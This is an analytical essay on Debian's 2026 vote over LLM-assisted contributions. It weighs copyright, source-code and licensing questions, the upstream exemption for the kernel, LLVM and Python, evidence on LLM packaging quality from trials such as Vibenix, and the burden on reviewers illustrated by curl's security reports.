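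The number of matches alone would not be enough. Matches in build files mean little, because there are only a few sensible ways to write them and different packages share many of the same lines. GCC's policy allows for this by applying only to contributions large enough to be legally significant. A match on a long, distinctive function would be more significant, and the remedy would depend on where the function came from. If it came from a free program with a compatible licence, Debian could usually fix the mistake by adding the missing notice. If the licences conflicted, or the code was proprietary, somebody would have to remove the function or replace it with new code.

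### Can an AI company's terms restrict the output?

An AI company can also restrict the use of output by contract, whoever owns the copyright. It could, for example, forbid customers to use the output commercially or in a competing product. A free licence can't discriminate against a field of work, so a contributor who had agreed to those terms would be granting Debian's users freedoms she had promised not to use herself.

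The restriction would normally bind the customer but not someone who later installed Debian, because that person never agreed to it. The company could sue that person under copyright law only if it owned the copyright in the output, which the Copyright Office's view makes unlikely for purely generated code. The contributor would therefore carry most of the legal risk, although Debian would still have good reason not to invite people to break their contracts.

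Companies write different terms and can change them, so the answer depends on the tool and the date. But contributors can read the terms, which makes this doubt easier to resolve than the question of hidden copying. Geiger did not mention the terms in his copyright argument, and Nussbaum's proposal for conditional permission was the only one to address them explicitly. Glaser's counter-proposal, quoted on Debian's list, would have made the output's licensing status depend much more on the tool, because it treated output as no freer than the model that produced it.

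### How should Debian handle the remaining risk?

Lucas Nussbaum made contributors responsible for checking for copied code before submitting their work, but his final text required less of them than his first draft. In the February draft, contributors whose LLM output included existing third-party material had to verify that it was available under a compatible licence and supply notice, attribution and information about the licence terms. By August, they only had to verify that they had "the right to submit it under the relevant open source license".

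The practical difference may be small where the original licence already requires people to keep its notices, as many free licences do, because a contributor would have no right to submit the code without them. But under the February wording, every contributor who found third-party material would have left a record of its origin that a reviewer could check. The later wording allows contributors to check privately and record nothing.

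In both versions, the duty applies if the output contains somebody else's code, but Nussbaum didn't explain how a contributor would discover that. A contributor could search for distinctive lines or run a code comparison tool, but neither version requires it. A careful person who recognises nothing suspicious would meet the condition as written and might still submit a copied function.

In Proposal E, the neutral text that won, Haber took no position on whether anyone can copyright AI output or whether it derives from other works. His rule against material whose legal status contributors can't "reasonably justify" depends heavily on the word "reasonably". A Developer who shares Geiger's view could say that nobody can justify the status of any LLM output. Haber can't have meant that, since he also wrote that Debian doesn't prohibit these tools. He must have expected contributors to tolerate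 some uncertainty, but he let them decide how much.

Mahinovs was content to rely on the existing rules but would have liked some guidance, outside the resolution, on the legal side of using AI. It could at least have covered how large a passage must be to warrant a search, and which tools have problematic terms. Without guidance, two careful Developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same patch.

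Kastner offered indirect evidence that the risk is tolerable. Large companies boast of how much they use LLMs for programming, and he inferred that their usually cautious lawyers see no meaningful danger. This is some evidence, but companies may accept a legal risk because they expect it to cost them little. Another participant gave the example of companies that omit the years from copyright notices to save developers' time, judging that this is unlikely to cost them anything, even though the most cautious legal advice would be to keep the years. A large company can also find other arguments to win a lawsuit. A volunteer project has fewer lawyers, and keeping its promise of free software to its users takes more than avoiding lawsuits.

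In Debian's 2024 discussion, Russ Allbery preferred to deal with licence violations as people reported them. He accepted that Debian might eventually have to judge a disputed case itself, but hoped that society would have settled more of the law by then. He also expected most of the trouble to come through upstream software. He doubted that members could agree on the moral question, because some think all software copyright is a mistake and others believe strongly in an author's right to control how people use their work.

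Dowland wrote in a message to Debian's members that it might be safer to forbid some LLM-produced material now and relax the rule later than to allow it now and forbid it later. He feared a "fruit of the poisoned tree" situation. The phrase comes from American criminal law, where evidence from an unlawful search can taint whatever the police find through it. In Debian's case, developers might build for years on code that the project then had to remove.

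Allbery's approach works well if infringements turn up one at a time, because a maintainer can replace each copied function when somebody reports it. It would work badly if a court ruled against all of a tool's output, because Debian would have to find every contribution made with that tool. Haber's text leaves disclosure optional, so the records would be incomplete. The case for waiting is therefore stronger if contributors disclose their use of LLMs.

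Dowland's caution would avoid that search, but Debian would turn away useful work in the meantime. His reasoning also doesn't fully support Geiger's ban. Dowland wanted a position that members could refine or overturn as they learned more, and he noted in February that no proposal yet expressed his view. Geiger's ban would have been much harder to relax, because he wanted it in the Social Contract. A position statement with the same restrictions would have suited Dowland's reasoning better. No one put exactly that on the ballot, although Spreemann's ban on LLM output came close and needed only a simple majority.

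### What is the source code of a prompted program?

Bdale Garbee, who later seconded Haber's text, raised a licensing problem that would remain even if every copyright question were resolved favourably. The DFSG require programs to include their source code, and the Debian Wiki notes that the FTP masters interpreted this as applying to all packages. Debian's members often use the GPL's definition of source, which is the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. In a 2015 Debian discussion, for example, a participant argued that a JavaScript file was not source if a program had inserted its line of about 1,400 characters, because the program would have generated the file from the real source.

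Garbee asked what the preferred form of modification would be for code produced by prompting an LLM. Nussbaum answered that it was the prompt.

If prompts count as source, an LLM-written program without its prompts would be like a compiled program without its source code, and would not meet the DFSG. Yet neither version of Nussbaum's proposal asked contributors to keep or submit their prompts.

Having the prompts wouldn't solve the problem either. Debian wants to build software from source, partly because generated files can drift from their source over time while the build process breaks unnoticed. To rebuild a program from a prompt, a maintainer would need the model that wrote it, and AI companies retire their models. Even while the model is available, the same prompt can produce different code on different days. Debian could keep a copy of a downloadable model, but members would then have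 to reconsider whether such models are free software, a question they dropped in 2025.

LWN readers discussed these difficulties in March, in the comments on its report on the February debate. One argued in *Preferred form of modification* (2026) that LLM output varies because of how companies run the models, not because it inherently must. But coding assistants combine several LLM sessions with web searches, file access and further instructions from the user, and the commenter compared distributing all this input to distributing a picture as a list of brush strokes. Another reader, gf2p8affineqb (2026), thought in *Preferred form of modification* that repeatable output wouldn't be enough anyway, because changing a line of ordinary source code has a local, predictable effect, while nobody can predict how changing a prompt will alter an LLM's output.

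These objections suggest that Nussbaum gave the wrong answer for most LLM-assisted work. The GPL's test is which form of a work people prefer to edit, and a maintainer who finds a bug in an LLM-written script will normally open the script and change it. If she asks another model to help, it will also work on the script. The original prompt is more like a user's email requesting a feature, which nobody treats as its source code. *Proposal Alternative* (2025), a text from the debate over AI models that year, takes the similarly practical view that software meets the source requirement if it has a free licence and Debian's members can in practice modify what they have.

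The answer would change if a project's developers stopped editing the code and instead had an LLM regenerate the program from scratch for every release, using a detailed written specification. The specification would then be the form they preferred to modify, so Debian would have to ask for it and find a way to build from it. None of the eight proposals covered this case, so Debian's reviewers would have to decide it under the existing source requirement.

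## Can Debian refuse LLM work of its own while shipping other people's?

Geiger applied his copyright argument only to direct contributions. His ban exempted upstream software, including patches and security fixes, even though upstream software makes up most of what Debian distributes. Mahinovs called the ban the "most inconsistent" proposal on the ballot. He argued that if the copyright status of LLM output really is unclear, Debian should refuse all software that contains any and fork the Linux kernel (start its own separate version) from a release that predates AI tools.

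He similarly complained that under Spreemann's Proposal G, the ban on LLM output, a developer could write code with an LLM outside Debian and package it the next day.

### LLM-assisted work in the kernel, LLVM and Python

Debian's stable releases use long-term-support kernels, older versions that their maintainers keep safe by copying selected fixes from newer ones. In a February message to Debian's voting list, the veteran kernel developer Theodore Ts'o wrote that these maintainers had used neural networks to find suitable fixes even before LLMs, and now used LLM-based tools when a copied fix conflicted with the older code. Debian's users therefore can't count on avoiding LLM-assisted kernel code by staying on an old release.

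Ts'o was replying to someone who had mentioned elementary OS, an Ubuntu-based system that refuses AI-generated contributions. He thought its rule was too vague and that, if "AI" included neural networks, elementary OS might be breaking it by shipping the kernel. But a rule about contributions to elementary OS needn't cover a kernel that other people write.

Ts'o's other example was a series of 61 kernel patches that changed the type of the number identifying a file inside the kernel, so that it would always be 64 bits long. An LLM generated most of the series, and a senior kernel developer checked it. In his message to Debian's members, Ts'o described the work as drudgery that a person could have done more slowly with search-and-replace and trial builds. He added that the LLM's part in such work would be very hard to detect unless the developer disclosed it.

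In *AI in Linux*, the programmer Drew DeVault (2026), who opposes the kernel's use of AI, counted just over 1,200 kernel changes with an "Assisted-by" tag from September 2025 to late July 2026. Most of the tags indicated help from an LLM. This is a small share of the tens of thousands of changes the kernel takes in each year, but the count leaves out changes by anyone who used an LLM and didn't say so.

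The Linux kernel now has a written policy that permits AI-assisted code. The policy, *AI Coding Assistants*, requires the code to be compatible with the kernel's licence, and a human must review it, take full responsibility for it and certify its origin. An AI agent may not certify the code's origin. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the policy arrived with Linux 7.0 and that AI-assisted patches should carry the "Assisted-by" tag.

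LLVM, a set of components for building compilers, has a similar policy. It lets contributors use any tool if they review the output before asking anyone else to, and expects them to label substantial amounts of generated content. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* likewise make the submitter responsible, but describe disclosure as "appreciated, while not required". In a Python forum thread, *Should Claude Code's usage be described in the code/docs somewhere?*, participants discussed how to document an LLM tool's role in the language's own code.

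Debian couldn't use these disclosures to sort LLM-written code from the rest. LLVM's developers say their labels are meant to help reviewers, and "not to track which parts of LLVM are generated". A member of Python's team wrote in *I am concerned about LLM code in Python* that reviewers now have to assume every submission involved AI tools. The member thought Python could rule them out only by refusing public submissions and vetting the core developers' own tools, which would be unreasonable.

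### Glaser's rule for all software

Unlike Geiger's ban, Glaser's counter-proposal did not exempt upstream software. In *[RFCv3] Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, Glaser (2025) treated a model's output as a derivative work of its training data and the user's prompt, if these were original enough for copyright. He compared a model to a program that compresses files with some loss of detail and then decompresses them. As evidence, he cited research on extracting training data from ChatGPT.

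He concluded that any work made with a model "can at most be as free as the model itself". For a model to enter main, everything in its training data would have to be available under a free licence, and others would have to be able to retrain it with Debian's own tools and get effectively the same result. If its makers had ignored the licences of works they trained it on, neither the model nor a program written with its help could enter even non-free.

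Ansgar Burchardt replied on Debian's voting list that this would ban the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter, LLVM and every package that depends on them, probably from non-free as well, and asked what the plan was. Glaser had said he had little time for the proposal. Burchardt suggested that if Glaser had no time to maintain all this software either, the alternative was to shut Debian down. During the 2025 debate over AI models, a commenter on LWN had already noticed that the rule reached well beyond such models, and thought this had received too little attention.

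Burchardt read the rule correctly. Debian's maintainers sometimes remove non-free files from upstream source before packaging it, but they couldn't remove LLM-assisted changes as easily. A series like the one Ts'o described alters function parameters, variables and print statements across many existing files, and later changes may build on it.

Debian would also need to know which model had helped, because under Glaser's rule the program's status depends on the model's. Kernel contributors used to name the model in their tags. In *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, Christian Brauner (2026) proposed in July that they write only "LLM", arguing that naming particular models gave their makers free advertising and gave readers little information. With that change, the tags would not show Debian which model was used, even when contributors filled them in honestly.

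Glaser's transition periods would not have given Debian time to adapt. He allowed four extra years for some packages that contained an AI model, but he exempted software that people had merely written with a model only until the release of Debian 13. Debian 13 had already been out for six months when he resubmitted the text in February 2026.

Still, Burchardt showed only that the rule would be unworkable for Debian. If every output did derive from the model's training data, Debian would have a legal problem with the kernel no matter how much it needed the kernel. Kastner gave a better reply to Glaser by arguing that a work derives from another only if somebody can show a connection between the two.

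Glaser treated all LLM-assisted software alike, so Debian would have lost the kernel. Geiger kept the kernel by treating the same kind of code in two different ways.

### Which reasons for a ban survive the exemption?

Mahinovs is right about copyright. Whether a function infringes copyright depends on its contents and origin, and Debian distributes it to the same users whether a Debian member or a kernel developer submitted it. Geiger had argued against a "special exception", but when he exempted upstream projects he gave one to most of the LLM output that Debian is likely to ship.

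Geiger's defenders could answer that Debian relies on upstream projects to check their own code, which it does. Packages already in Debian return to the NEW queue when they add new components, and in early 2026 a member of the licensing team accepted a new kernel version there automatically. The reviewer commented in Debian's *linux 6.19~rc6-1~exp1* (2026) that Linux does its own licence checking and "we are not going to second-guess them". But no upstream project checks a script that a Debian member writes for Debian.

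But a kernel developer who vouches for an LLM-written patch knows no more about where the code came from than a Debian maintainer would. LLVM's developers say that AI raises unresolved copyright questions, and they make each contributor responsible. If Debian accepts that assurance from people it has never vetted, it has little reason to refuse it from its own Developers. This defence therefore supports something like Nussbaum's conditional permission rather than a ban.

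A more modest defence is that Debian can avoid adding to a risk it can't eliminate. That is coherent, but it doesn't meet Geiger's demand for "absolute clarity", and a ban would reduce the risk only slightly, because Debian's own packaging and tools are a small part of the system. As Martin Paul Eve (2026) wrote on Mastodon two days after voting closed, a ban would not have kept AI out of Debian.

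Mahinovs pushed the argument too far when he wrote that, to be consistent, Debian would also have to reject security fixes for problems that people had found with AI. A fix written by a person contains no LLM output, even if someone used AI to find the bug, so doubts about the copyright in LLM output give no reason to refuse it.

The charge has less force against Geiger's argument about quality. His main example was packaging, where conventions have changed and a model may mix old ones with new. Debian can trust the kernel's reviewers to judge kernel code and still doubt LLM-written packaging, which a Developer can often upload without anyone else checking it first. But Geiger also claimed that an LLM can never know whether its output is correct. That applies to kernel patches as much as to packaging, and a mistake in the kernel can do far more damage.

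The charge of inconsistency is weakest against the arguments about reviewers' time and newcomers' learning. Other kernel developers review a 61-patch series for the kernel, but a Debian member has to review an LLM-written package from a newcomer to Debian. Spreemann based Proposal G on this kind of unequal burden, so he could exempt upstream work without contradicting himself. LLVM's developers make a similar distinction inside one project. They accept LLM-assisted code in general but forbid using AI tools to fix issues labelled "good first issue", which they set aside for beginners to learn from. They object because nobody would learn anything from writing the code, even if it were identical to what a beginner would have written.

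By this reasoning, Mahinovs's example of the program packaged the next day also depends on who uses and maintains the program. If it has its own users and developers, they review and maintain it, and Debian takes on only the packaging. If its author is the only person who works on it and Debian is its only user, moving it elsewhere changes little. Geiger and Spreemann both covered software written for Debian, such as lintian, but neither said how to distinguish it from a program that a Developer keeps in a personal repository and calls upstream.

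Going through upstream makes more sense for patches. Suppose a maintainer sends an LLM-written fix to the upstream project, and Debian imports it once upstream accepts it. The code and its copyright status are the same as if she had added it directly to the Debian package, but the people who know the program best have now looked at it.

Members who object to AI companies' behavior can also consistently refuse to use LLMs while shipping software from people who do, much as someone can boycott a company without cutting off every friend who buys from it. But the boycott is becoming harder to keep up. DeVault reports that kernel contributors increasingly have to respond to reviews from Sashiko, an LLM-based tool, so a Debian member who sends a handwritten fix to the kernel may still have to deal with an LLM.

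### Can Debian control only its own work?

In Debian's published text of the climate statement, Levsen argued for leaving upstream projects alone because a distribution "cannot really impose LLM policies on other projects". Upstream projects do set their own policies. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, has said that Linux is not an anti-AI project and that people who dislike this can fork it or walk away.

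But Debian does decide what enters its archive. It can't make a company release a program under a free licence, yet it keeps the program out of main until the company does. Debian could in principle treat LLM-assisted software the same way, so its lack of authority over other projects doesn't explain the exemption.

Jackson gave a better explanation in Proposal C, the call to reject LLMs. He wrote that ideally no software Debian relies on would contain LLM output. Many upstream projects disagree, so he considered a complete ban "currently impractical". He thus admitted that Debian would fall short of his principle, and justified this on practical grounds.

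DeVault argues that nobody could maintain a separate version of the kernel in practice, because of its size, how fast it changes and how much its developers collectively know. If Debian went back to a kernel from before AI tools, its members would have to write later security fixes themselves or import ones whose origin they couldn't verify.

This reasoning covers the kernel, Python and LLVM, but not small utilities that have handwritten alternatives. Debian could reject a new LLM-written utility without losing much, provided that the author disclosed how it was made. Jackson asked decision-makers to discourage LLMs as far as practical, which might have encouraged such refusals but didn't require them.

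Geiger left the matter open in the clause he wanted to add to the Social Contract. After listing the direct contributions that Debian would refuse, he wrote that upstream projects written with LLM assistance "may be included at a later date". He probably meant that the ban might one day extend to them. But the words could also mean that Debian might one day admit such projects, implying that it didn't yet allow them. The exemption in his preamble contradicts the second reading, but the preamble would not have been part of the Social Contract.

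## Is LLM-assisted work good enough for Debian?

Geiger's second reason for the ban was quality. He argued that a model can never "know" whether its output is correct, because it only produces likely combinations of its training data. He accepted that such output was good enough in some settings, but argued that it was not good enough for a system that people choose for its stability.

### Old and new conventions in one package

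Geiger's main example was packaging. Debian's members have packaged software for more than thirty years and have often changed how they do it, so a model trained on their packages learns old practices along with new ones. In the rationale that Debian published with Proposal A, the ban, Geiger predicted that an LLM-written package would mix material from every period and have watch files that don't work, overrides out of context and "imaginary copyright".

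A watch file contains the address where an upstream project publishes its releases and a pattern for recognising version numbers. Debian's tools use it to alert the maintainer to new releases. The format is now in its fifth version, so a model trained on thousands of older files may use an outdated version or mix two versions. It may also give an address that doesn't exist.

"Override" has two meanings in packaging, and Geiger didn't specify which he meant. It can be a note that makes lintian, the checking tool, ignore a warning the maintainer considers mistaken, or an instruction in the package's build file that replaces a standard build step. Both kinds depend on the package. A lintian override that a model copies from elsewhere may hide a real fault, and a copied build instruction may leave out a step the new package needs.

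The copyright file lists the copyright holders and licence for each part of the source. Somebody has to go through the source files to write it properly. Without this check, a model can produce a convincing list containing a name or year that appears nowhere in the source.

Some of these faults are much easier to find than others. Anyone can run a watch file and see whether it finds the current release. Lintian reports overrides that match no warning, but it can't check whether a maintainer had a good reason to silence a warning that does apply. A package with an invented copyright holder still compiles, installs and runs, so somebody will find the mistake only by comparing the copyright file with the source.

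Geiger conceded that LLMs might be of some limited use to an experienced packager, but wrote that a newcomer would not know how to fix the output. This is a better argument for restricting newcomers than for a ban that also covers Developers with twenty years' experience. It also has little to do with translations or websites, although Geiger extended his concerns about accuracy to them in a single sentence.

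The sources Geiger cited for LLMs' inaccuracy don't concern packaging either. One is a November 2023 Northeastern University article about chatbots' "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. Another is a 2025 study of a model's inner workings; he linked to its section on whether the reasoning a model writes out matches how it reached its answer. The third is a MarketWatch story about OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calling hallucinations more a feature than a bug. The 2025 study was about sixteen months old when Geiger submitted the ban, and coding tools had changed a great deal in that time.

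### Is human work any better?

Russ Allbery had answered the quality argument months before Geiger made it. In *Distributions quote of the week* (Allbery, 2026), a message that LWN reprinted in March, he argued that the worst software in Debian's archive is "the product of human ingenuity". His example was procmail, a program for sorting email. It is notorious for its eccentric coding style and for handling text with handwritten C code in places where a mistake can create a security hole. He doubted that LLMs would ever produce worse software than human programmers have.

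Allbery wanted Debian to remove software for poor quality. Debian can already judge quality by bug rates, security reports, user complaints and features that broke between releases. He didn't think knowing which tools upstream developers had used would add much.

That works for upstream programs with a long history, which Allbery was discussing. A new package or patch has no bug record, and by the time it has one, users will have suffered from its faults. The worst handwritten program is also no guide to how often each kind of work goes wrong. If one in twenty handwritten packages had a serious fault and one in two LLM-written packages did, Debian would have a reason to treat them differently, even if a person had written the worst package.

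Allbery shared the critics' worry about the volume of bad code that people can now generate with LLM agents. Antoine Beaupré, a Developer who packages several tools for using LLMs despite disliking the technology, gave an example of how volume affects checking. In *A more nuanced view of LLMs*, Beaupré (2026) described an update to Anthropic's Python library that added 72,281 lines across 806 files. He normally reads the changes in packages he uploads, but he did not read all of these. He suspected that much of the code was garbage, though he didn't establish how much of it an LLM had written.

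Ts'o described a more favourable case on Debian's voting list, a mostly LLM-generated series of 61 patches by other kernel developers. He offered it as a real example in place of the "strawman" uses that people had been debating. The series made the same change throughout the kernel, and a person making it by hand would have used warnings from trial builds to find what still needed fixing.

The senior developer who checked the series didn't have to rely on the model's accuracy, because the compiler would flag many of the places where a change was missing or wrong. Ts'o thought the example was less impressive than AI executives' marketing suggested and less threatening than their critics feared. The example shows that an expert can get sound work from an LLM when the task is tedious and well defined and an independent check exists. Some packaging work is like this, but a compiler can't detect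 a copyright holder that an LLM has invented.

### Packages that build but don't work

*Vibenix* (Monis, Schwaighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports a systematic trial of LLM packaging for Nix, another system for packaging software. A Nix recipe has to declare everything a program needs, and Nix then builds the program in a closed environment without network access, so a recipe that omits a necessary part usually fails at once. The Vibenix agent writes a recipe, tries to build it, gives the error log to an LLM, and repeats until the build succeeds or the attempts run out. The researchers tested it on packages that people had added to Nix's collection between August and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the human-written recipes.

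Using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the agent produced packages that built in 95.3% of 466 cases, at an average cost of 14 cents each. The researchers also tried an existing tool that prompts the model once for a complete recipe and never tests the result. With the same model, that tool succeeded in 5.6% of the 427 cases it could run. The tools differed in several ways, but repeated building and repairing accounted for most of the gap. With almost all of its other aids switched off, the agent still succeeded in 85.8% of a sample of 267 cases.

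These results weaken Geiger's argument that a model can't know whether it is right. Even if that is true of the model alone, an agent can run the build and use the error log as outside evidence. Work on Spack, a packaging system for supercomputers, supports the same conclusion. *LLMs as Packagers of HPC Software* (2025) describes a valid recipe as unlikely on the first attempt, and its system, SpackIt, also uses build results to repair recipes. Geiger's description fits somebody who pastes a chatbot's first answer into a package much better than it fits an agent that uses build results to correct its work.

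However, many of the packages that built didn't work. Monis and colleagues manually compared a sample of 100 with the human-made versions in a virtual machine and found that only 47% of Claude's packages worked correctly. One mistake was to package a Python library as though it were a program for users to run. The researchers suspected that such mistakes let a package skip some of the checks meant for it. Nix's maintainers had written tests for some of the human-made versions, and 86% of Claude's packages that were run through those tests passed, so automated testing had missed a large share of the failures.

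The researchers then added a stage in which the model ran the finished package in a virtual machine, criticised it and revised the recipe. This raised the share of working packages from 47% to 82% and more than doubled the cost. A packager who tests everything could use the results as a starting point, but a failure rate of nearly one in five would be terrible for uploads that nobody checks.

The trial also covered looking after existing packages, which is most of a Debian maintainer's work. The agent updated 267 Nix packages whose recipes needed more than a new version number, and 87.6% of them built. Where maintainers had written tests for the package, Claude's version passed them 79% of the time.

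A similar trial on Debian could go better, because this one used small models from 2025 and Developers had much stronger ones by the August vote, when Beaupré was using Claude Fable 5. It could also go worse, because the researchers left out packages that required changes to the program's source, and somebody had already successfully packaged every program in the trial. More than half of the programs were written in Python. The researchers also used the human-made recipes as the standard of correctness, so the trial can't show how often people get a package wrong at the first attempt, and Allbery's argument depends on that comparison.

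The trial also did not test the three faults on Geiger's list, because Nix recipes have no Debian watch files, lintian overrides or file-by-file copyright records. An invented copyright holder would not show up in the build log, so an agent that fixes whatever stops the build would have no reason to correct it.

*BuildBench* (2025) tested agents on compiling open-source programs and found that they failed most often because a package was missing or was the wrong version. Agents also gave up after a few attempts, or failed with one build method without trying another that the project supported. The failures inspected by hand came from an agent using o3-mini, a model from early 2025.

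The developers of PikaOS, a Linux system that rebuilds Debian packages, designed their repair agent to allow for such failures. *Building Neo Brunel, Our Self-Healing Package Builder* explains that the agent first checks whether changing the package could help. If a build machine has broken or the source is unavailable, the agent sends the problem straight to a person. Otherwise it writes a patch and tries the build again, and after three failures it stops and requests help.

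Coding models have improved quickly on general benchmarks. Monis and colleagues note that models at first solved fewer than 4% of the real GitHub problems in SWE-bench, while agents with leading models now solve over 70% in a version called SWE-bench Verified. The versions contain different problems, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is clearly large. These benchmarks count a patch as successful if the patched program passes its tests. They don't measure whether a maintainer would accept the patch, or how much of it somebody would have to rewrite a year later. Later rework matters a great deal to Debian's maintainers because they often keep a package for a decade.

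### What Debian's packagers have found

Mahinovs wrote in August 2026 that the faults on Geiger's list had not existed in the real world for at least a year. He gave no test or example to support this.

Experienced packagers disagreed about LLMs in a June 2025 exchange on a Debian mailing list. The Developer Otto Kekäläinen advised against using them to generate code because they produced so many bad results in Debian's context, but he found them good at reviewing code, and faster and cheaper than waiting for a person. Nussbaum's experience was better. He treated the LLM as an inexperienced coworker: he decided what he wanted, asked for it, reviewed the result carefully, and then corrected it himself or asked again. In the debate on the resolution, he also suggested that contributors could have an AI tool review their work before submitting it, much as Debian already advises them to run lintian.

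Practical experience since then gives Mahinovs some support. In July, days before Geiger submitted the ban, Benencia (2026) reported in *Debian contributions* on a batch of packaging he had done mostly with an LLM's help. He had updated watch files to version 5 of the format, added automated tests, and fixed a bug that made a file-recovery program read memory outside the area set aside for it. He described the experience as positive overall.

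The report is a good counterexample to Geiger's prediction that LLM-written packages would "generally be unfit for upload", but not to his worry about newcomers, since Benencia has packaged software for years. Benencia wrote that he can tell when the results are inadequate, which implies that they sometimes are. He didn't say which changes the LLM had made. One of his tests, in a small package for setting up servers, had blocked a new version of the Chromium browser from moving towards Debian's next release until he fixed the test. A person may well have written it, but the incident shows that a minor packaging mistake can delay other software.

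Experience doesn't always protect people from a bad answer. Beaupré, who knows mail servers well and does not use LLMs for packaging, described asking Claude Fable 5, a recent model, how to clear a backlog of outgoing email. It suggested turning off a set of mail filters. That cleared the backlog, but one filter also added the signatures that other providers use to recognise genuine mail, which neither he nor the model had taken into account, and Gmail promptly blocked the messages. The advice correctly answered his question but caused damage because of a detail of his system that he hadn't mentioned. Geiger's observation that every Debian package is unique points to the same problem in packaging, which would remain even if models stopped mixing old conventions with new ones.

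Better instructions may help coding agents follow Debian's conventions. Benencia wanted Debian to produce standard "skills", written guidance that an agent reads before it starts work, so that it follows current practice instead of whatever was most common in its training data. The programmer cosgroveb (2026) published one, *debian-packaging-agent-skill*, that covers Debian's policy and several programming languages, but warned that it wasn't ready for official Debian packages. An LLM wrote most of it, and such guidance could contain the outdated conventions it is supposed to correct unless experienced packagers check it first.

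Mahinovs went too far, at least about LLM packaging in general. In the Nix trial, packages produced by a small model current in late 2025 failed about half the time until the model could run and revise them. Geiger went too far in the other direction when he assumed that the faults were inherent in the technology, since failures fell sharply in the same trial when people changed how they used the model.

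Debian could test for the three disputed faults fairly easily. It could give the same upstream programs to newcomers working by hand, newcomers using an agent, and experienced packagers, then have reviewers check the packages without knowing who made them. Rejections from the NEW queue are less reliable evidence. The queue's reviewers promise to cite a rule for each rejection, but under Haber's winning text nobody has to tell them whether an LLM wrote the package.

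### Hess's worry about boilerplate

Joey Hess was a Debian Developer for 18 years and left the project twelve years ago. In *Debian and the sirens*, Hess (2026) feared instead that LLMs would be good enough to make Debian's members stop simplifying things. He wrote the post before he knew the result of the vote and published it afterwards.

His example was debhelper, a set of packaging commands he created. When he joined Debian, every package had a long, complicated build file called debian/rules, full of obscure boilerplate. Packagers often copied the file from another package and modified it until the build worked. Hess first replaced the boilerplate with a standard series of commands, and later reduced most of those to a few lines. Three unnecessary lines remained because of what he considered a legalistic reading of Debian's policy. He thought removing them from many thousands of packages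 would have brought a large benefit, but the rule had already become impossible to change.

Hess built debhelper because writing the old packaging files was tedious. He wrote that if he had had an LLM thirty years ago, he might have let it generate those files with all their complexity. Packagers would have saved the same effort, but Debian would have kept the complicated files, and people would still have had to read them whenever something broke. Better models weaken Geiger's objection but strengthen Hess's, because people have less reason to eliminate work that a model does well.

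By Hess's own account, though, Debian had failed to remove the last three lines long before anyone could use an LLM. Tedium wasn't enough to get them removed, because the obstacle was agreement over policy. LLMs can also make simplification easier. Ts'o gave the example of a uniform change across a huge program, and much of Benencia's LLM-assisted work consisted of removing things. He dropped four libraries from one package and asked Debian to delete three others that were obsolete or that his own packages no longer needed. But he had set out to simplify before he turned to the tools, and Hess worries that fewer people will want to simplify.

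Hess also compared Debian with Guix, a newer system that can import a program and all its dependencies from the collections of a dozen programming languages. The results are usually acceptable. Debian's policies make this hard for an ordinary program. Hess expected that some members might use LLMs to do the work instead of changing the policies. Debian's development would then depend on proprietary software, and its members would be left with even duller tasks.

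The dependence on proprietary software may be avoidable. In the Nix trial, GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, produced working packages in 76% of the hand-checked cases after revision, close to Claude's 82%. But Beaupré observed that people mostly talk about local models as a fallback and actually use the big commercial services. If Debian's packagers do the same, they could end up with policies that are practical to follow only while those companies sell access at a price volunteers can afford.

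## Does LLM use burden reviewers and stop newcomers from learning?

Geiger's third reason for the ban was the effect of LLMs on Debian's community. In the rationale that Debian published with Proposal A, he argued that newcomers who submit LLM output put unnecessary strain on reviewers, which can lead to burnout. He added that newcomers who depend on LLMs don't learn how packaging works, so they can't take over when a burned-out Developer leaves.

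Mahinovs objected that Geiger was assuming every contribution would become careless "AI slop" and nobody would learn anything. Geiger's argument doesn't require that assumption, because Debian would have a problem even if reviewers' work grew only moderately or somewhat fewer newcomers became Developers. But Geiger gave no figures for either effect, so most of the evidence has to come from other projects.

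### Cheap to write, costly to review

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten newcomers each give Debian eight hours a month. A newcomer takes eight hours to package a small program by hand, and a Developer takes two hours to check the result. Each month, the newcomers submit ten packages and Developers spend 20 hours reviewing them.

Suppose an LLM then cuts the packaging time to one hour per package. If the newcomers still put in eight hours each, they submit 80 packages, which take 160 hours to review. With only 20 hours, reviewers get through ten, and the other 70 wait. This happens even if all the packages are good, because better work helps reviewers only if they can check it faster. To keep up, they would have to check each package in 15 minutes instead of two hours.

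The problem arises when someone else has to review the work. A Developer who uses an LLM on her own package can usually upload the result without review, so she saves time without taking up a reviewer's. Like Geiger's point about quality, the argument therefore supports restricting LLM use by newcomers more than banning it for everyone.

In the ballot text for Proposal G, the ban on LLM output, Spreemann attributed much of Debian's stability to contributors' trust in each other's work and respect for each other's time. He wrote that generative AI raises practical, legal and ethical concerns that require extra care, often from people other than the one using the tool. He expected this imbalance to erode contributors' trust.

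Spreemann didn't explain how, but one way could be through reviewers' trust. A tidy package used to show that somebody had spent a day on it, so a reviewer could give its author the benefit of the doubt. If anyone can produce one in an hour with an LLM, reviewers have less reason to do that, and they may become warier even of newcomers who never used an LLM.

### What happened at curl

The fullest public record of this kind of overload comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, described in *The pressure* how security reports took over his working days in 2026.

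The trouble began with bad reports to curl, which from 2019 paid people who found security holes. According to Stenberg, more than 15% of the reports in earlier years described a real vulnerability, but fewer than 5% did in 2025, after a surge of made-up reports generated by LLMs. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing even a false report could take from hours to several days and usually involved several members of a seven-person team. The team was then receiving three or four a week.

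Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for invented reports. By spring the invented reports had almost disappeared, but the total number of reports had risen. In April he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that the share describing real vulnerabilities was back at 15 or 16%. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, told him they had seen the same trend.

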